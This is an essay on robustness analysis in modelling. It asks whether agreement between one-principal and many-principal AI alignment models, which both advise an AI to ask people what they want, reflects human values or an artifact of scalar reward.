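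Alignment models likewise give each outcome one number, and the AI maximises the expected value of that number. The conditional claim is then that if such numbers can represent what people want, an AI should ask whenever the expected gain from asking exceeds the loss. The evidence that they can is mixed. Nielsen and Rigotti's results with simple gambles are fairly encouraging for representing what one person wants with such numbers, but nobody's choices support a particular unit for comparing Ana's numbers with Ben's.

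### Assumptions that every model shares

In 2011, Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova denied that robustness confirms anything. They argued that some false assumptions always survive the analysis, and that models are rarely independent because modellers use the same tools. In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) replied by distinguishing substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism the modeller cares about, from tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics manageable.

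Economists who study why firms cluster in one region, for instance, may assume that transport costs rise in proportion to distance, or that part of the cargo "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Low transport costs favour clustering under either assumption. Both assumptions are false, but we have no reason to expect their errors to bias the result in the same direction, so we can be more confident that neither error is responsible for it. Kuorikoski and colleagues grant that no model ever gets rid of all its false assumptions. This doesn't disqualify a model, since one with a slightly wrong gravitational constant can still represent gravity.

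Kuorikoski and colleagues defend robustness analysis but concede that it is sensible only when the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. They also accept that if a field rests on core assumptions that nobody ever questions, no amount of robustness analysis will bring it closer to confirming a mechanism. They don't think economics or biology is in such a bad state.

Houkes and Vaesen state the limitation more generally in *Robust!*: "Robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints". If every model of weights joined by springs on a frictionless plane predicted some behaviour, and we then observed it, we would have no more reason than before to trust models with frictionless planes. Whether agreement can provide even a little confirmation is still in dispute, and *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* counts Houkes and Vaesen among those who firmly deny it.

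It isn't obvious whether a scalar reward is a tractability assumption or a substantial claim about preferences. An engineer may use one for tractability, because training needs a single number to increase. To find out whether a result depends on that assumption, we would have to replace the scalar with something else, and neither the standard one-principal model nor the standard many-principal model does so. A follower of Harsanyi regards the scalar as a substantial claim about coherent preferences, which needs its own evidence. Agreement between the two models doesn't provide that evidence or show whether their results depend on the scalar.

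### A numerical case

Suppose we expect a model to yield a conclusion with probability 0.9 if the conclusion is true and 0.3 if it is false. These probabilities describe our uncertainty before we do the derivation, since whether a model implies something isn't a matter of chance. If we start with a probability of 0.5 that the conclusion is true and one model yields it, that probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

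Suppose the conclusion is initially as likely to be true as false, and a model's result is three times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. That result raises the conclusion's probability to 0.75. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain that such ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis. They discuss empirical evidence, but the same arithmetic applies to models. Two independent models make the odds 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If the second model's result follows from the first's, we were certain to get it once we had the first, whether or not the conclusion is true, so the probability stays at 0.75.

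Models can also be partly independent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared way of representing values forces the conclusion in every model, whether or not it is true. Otherwise the models are independent, and each yields the conclusion with probability 0.875 if it is true and 0.125 if it is false. Overall, a single model still yields the conclusion with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false.

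| Number of models, all agreeing | Independent | 20% chance that the representation forces the result | Later results follow from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Over 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Over 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

In the middle case, ten agreeing models give less support than one. Independent models would sometimes miss even a true conclusion, so agreement among all ten makes it more likely that the representation is forcing the result. Forced agreement carries no information, so the probability of the conclusion moves back towards 0.5. Stegenga and Menon show that, similarly, several empirical findings can together support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone, even when they rest on different materials and theories.

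Many theorems about what an AI should do belong in the last column, because a sufficiently general one-principal theorem already covers the group's weighted total as one possible reward. This reasoning doesn't extend to theorems that depend on how people behave. Knowing that Ana will answer an assistant honestly when it serves only her doesn't tell us whether she and Ben will be honest when they compete for influence, so a many-principal model can give a different result, and on this point it does.

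### Rival explanations

Very few real collections of models or experiments are fully independent. Orzack and Sober made this complaint about Levins's models, which share a biological assumption by design. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach uses the discovery of Brownian motion to explain why he thinks scientists don't need full independence.

On Schupbach's account, a new result supports an explanation when that explanation leads us to expect the result and a rival not yet ruled out leads us not to expect it. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He suspected that the plant's unusual grains were the cause, so he tried other kinds of pollen, and later mineral powders. The particles kept moving. The experiments were nearly the same, and a fault in one would have cast doubt on the others. But the other pollens ruled out the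 idea that only the first plant's grains move, and the minerals ruled out the idea that the movement is a sign of life.

Suppose that after the first result we give the favoured explanation a probability of 0.5, one rival 0.4, and all other explanations together 0.1. Suppose also that the new result is practically certain under the favoured explanation, practically impossible under the rival, and has an even chance under the others. Observing it then raises the probability of the favoured explanation to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If the result is also practically certain under the rival, that probability rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.53.

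Here the favoured explanation is that the advice to ask reflects something about what people want, and the rival is that it comes from giving every outcome one number. Adding Ben to Ana's model can't separate these explanations, because the group's welfare is also one number and we would expect the same advice under either.

Adding Ben shows that the advice doesn't depend on Ana being alone. However, the model gets this result by settling the conflict between them before the AI does anything. Once the weights are fixed, no remaining disagreement between Ana and Ben could change the AI's advice.

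### The case that the agreement is an artifact

One can argue that the models agree only because of how they represent values. Standard reinforcement learning needs a scalar reward, so researchers would probably have used one even if most human values were incommensurable. The one-principal and many-principal models would then agree just as they do now, so their agreement isn't evidence about whether most human values are commensurable.

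Much of the agreement also disappears when the representation changes. Of the four shared conclusions compared earlier, only the rule against choosing an option that everyone ranks below another holds in both models whether utilities lose comparability, cardinality or completeness. If the other three were facts about values that didn't depend on numbers, they should hold more often under these changes.

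Levins's growth rate is a close parallel. Biologists introduced r to describe how quickly populations grow, but it also implies how quickly they crash. Researchers introduced scalar rewards to give training a direction, but these rewards also imply that every pair of options has a ranking, even the two that Sartre's student faced. Few researchers set out to defend that claim, but a model that uses a scalar can't avoid it. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* describes the general danger that all the models in a family may share false components and owe their common result to them. It reserves high confidence for results that don't depend on any false assumption in the family.

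### The case that it is not

A defender can reply that the shared assumption is true. If a person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, numerical utilities can be derived from them rather than stipulated. If the axioms are requirements of rationality, someone who violates them is making a mistake she would want to correct, and an AI acting on her corrected preferences loses nothing by representing them with a scalar.

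Harsanyi's theorem extends the argument to groups that meet the same axioms and respect unanimous indifference. On this argument, the one-principal and many-principal models agree because coherent people and coherent groups have preferences with the same structure. That shared structure would be a fact about values, or at least about rational ones, and expected utility would only be a compact way to describe what someone prefers.

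This reply fits the standards that sceptics use. Orzack and Sober accept that a shared result is true if at least one of the models is true, and the defender claims to have a model whose relevant assumptions are true. Stegenga and Menon say that a background theory shared by several lines of evidence does no harm if it is well enough established, as wave optics is, but causes trouble if it is controversial. The completeness axiom is controversial. The student seems to have made no mistake in failing to rank his two options.

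Even if the axioms are sound, all the support for the conclusion comes from them. Suppose we are 70 per cent sure that the axioms are binding, and that the conclusion has an even chance of being true if they aren't. Once a one-principal model shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, its probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A many-principal model that derives it from the same axioms leaves the probability at 0.85. A better argument for the axioms would raise it, and a convincing counterexample to the completeness axiom would weaken the support from both models.

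The agreement does little to favour the axioms over their rivals, because nearly any view of human values would recommend asking people what they want, at least sometimes. If the axioms led to sensible advice in one model after another, that would be some reason to trust them, but a surprising conclusion that people came to accept after thinking about it would be better evidence.

The axioms are also not enough to derive the rule about when to ask. Someone who accepts all of them still has to choose weights for Ana and Ben, and a common unit for the AI's hypotheses about Ana, before calculating whether a question is worth asking.

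None of this would make the conclusion false. In the numerical case, as suspicion of the representation grew, the probability moved back towards its starting value of 0.5 but never fell below it. An AI might also have a good reason to ask, one that scalar models leave out. If Ruth Chang is right that the student can settle his choice by committing to one option, a machine should consult him even though he has no hidden ranking to report.

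### Models that would count as independent checks

Levins noticed what his first two models had in common and built a third without it, which is a good pattern to follow. In alignment, several alternatives could replace the shared assumptions, and they test different things.

| Replacement | Explanation of the agreement that it could rule out |
|---|---|
| Maximin or the Nash product instead of a sum | It depends on adding people's utilities |
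| Principals who may exaggerate | It depends on everybody answering honestly |
| Principals with different beliefs | It depends on everybody accepting the same probabilities |
| Rankings without utilities | It depends on the sizes of the numbers |
| Several utility functions for each person | It depends on every pair of options having a ranking |

Maximin and the Nash product can't rule out that the agreement comes from using scalars, because they also give each outcome one number, and the calculation with Ana's two answers works for any such number. Exaggerating principals and differing beliefs seriously test other assumptions, but each person still has a scalar utility. Only the last two rows change how the model represents an individual's values.

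We can apply both of these to the advice to ask. Suppose an AI serves Ana, Ben and Cleo, asking has no drawbacks, and everyone answers honestly. The AI has an answer it would give without asking, but it asks anyway and switches only if all three prefer a particular alternative. Nobody does worse by their own ranking than if the AI hadn't asked, and sometimes everybody does better. The argument uses no utilities, and it still works if the three people leave some pairs of answers unranked or if the AI serves only Ana.

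So the agreement about free questions does not depend on scalar reward. The structure behind it, in Weisberg's terms, is that information lets the AI switch when everyone it serves would gain. But this conclusion is modest, because it gives the AI no guidance when Ana and Ben want different answers.

The argument fails once asking burdens someone. If Ana has to spend a minute answering a question that may improve the result for Ben, the AI can't determine from their rankings whether his possible gain is worth her minute. Even when the AI serves only Ana, it has to weigh the minute against gains that differ between its hypotheses about her, which requires a common unit. The agreement about how often an AI should interrupt people therefore depends on scalars.

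A model without scalars is useless as a check if it assumes that an AI needs permission for everything it does, because it can then only imply that the AI should ask. A better candidate would start from the standards of a good assistant, as Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, without specifying when those standards call for a question. A good assistant also avoids pestering people, so this model might imply that the AI should go ahead without asking. If it implied that the AI should ask in the same cases as the scalar models do, that would be evidence that the conclusion doesn't come from the scalars.
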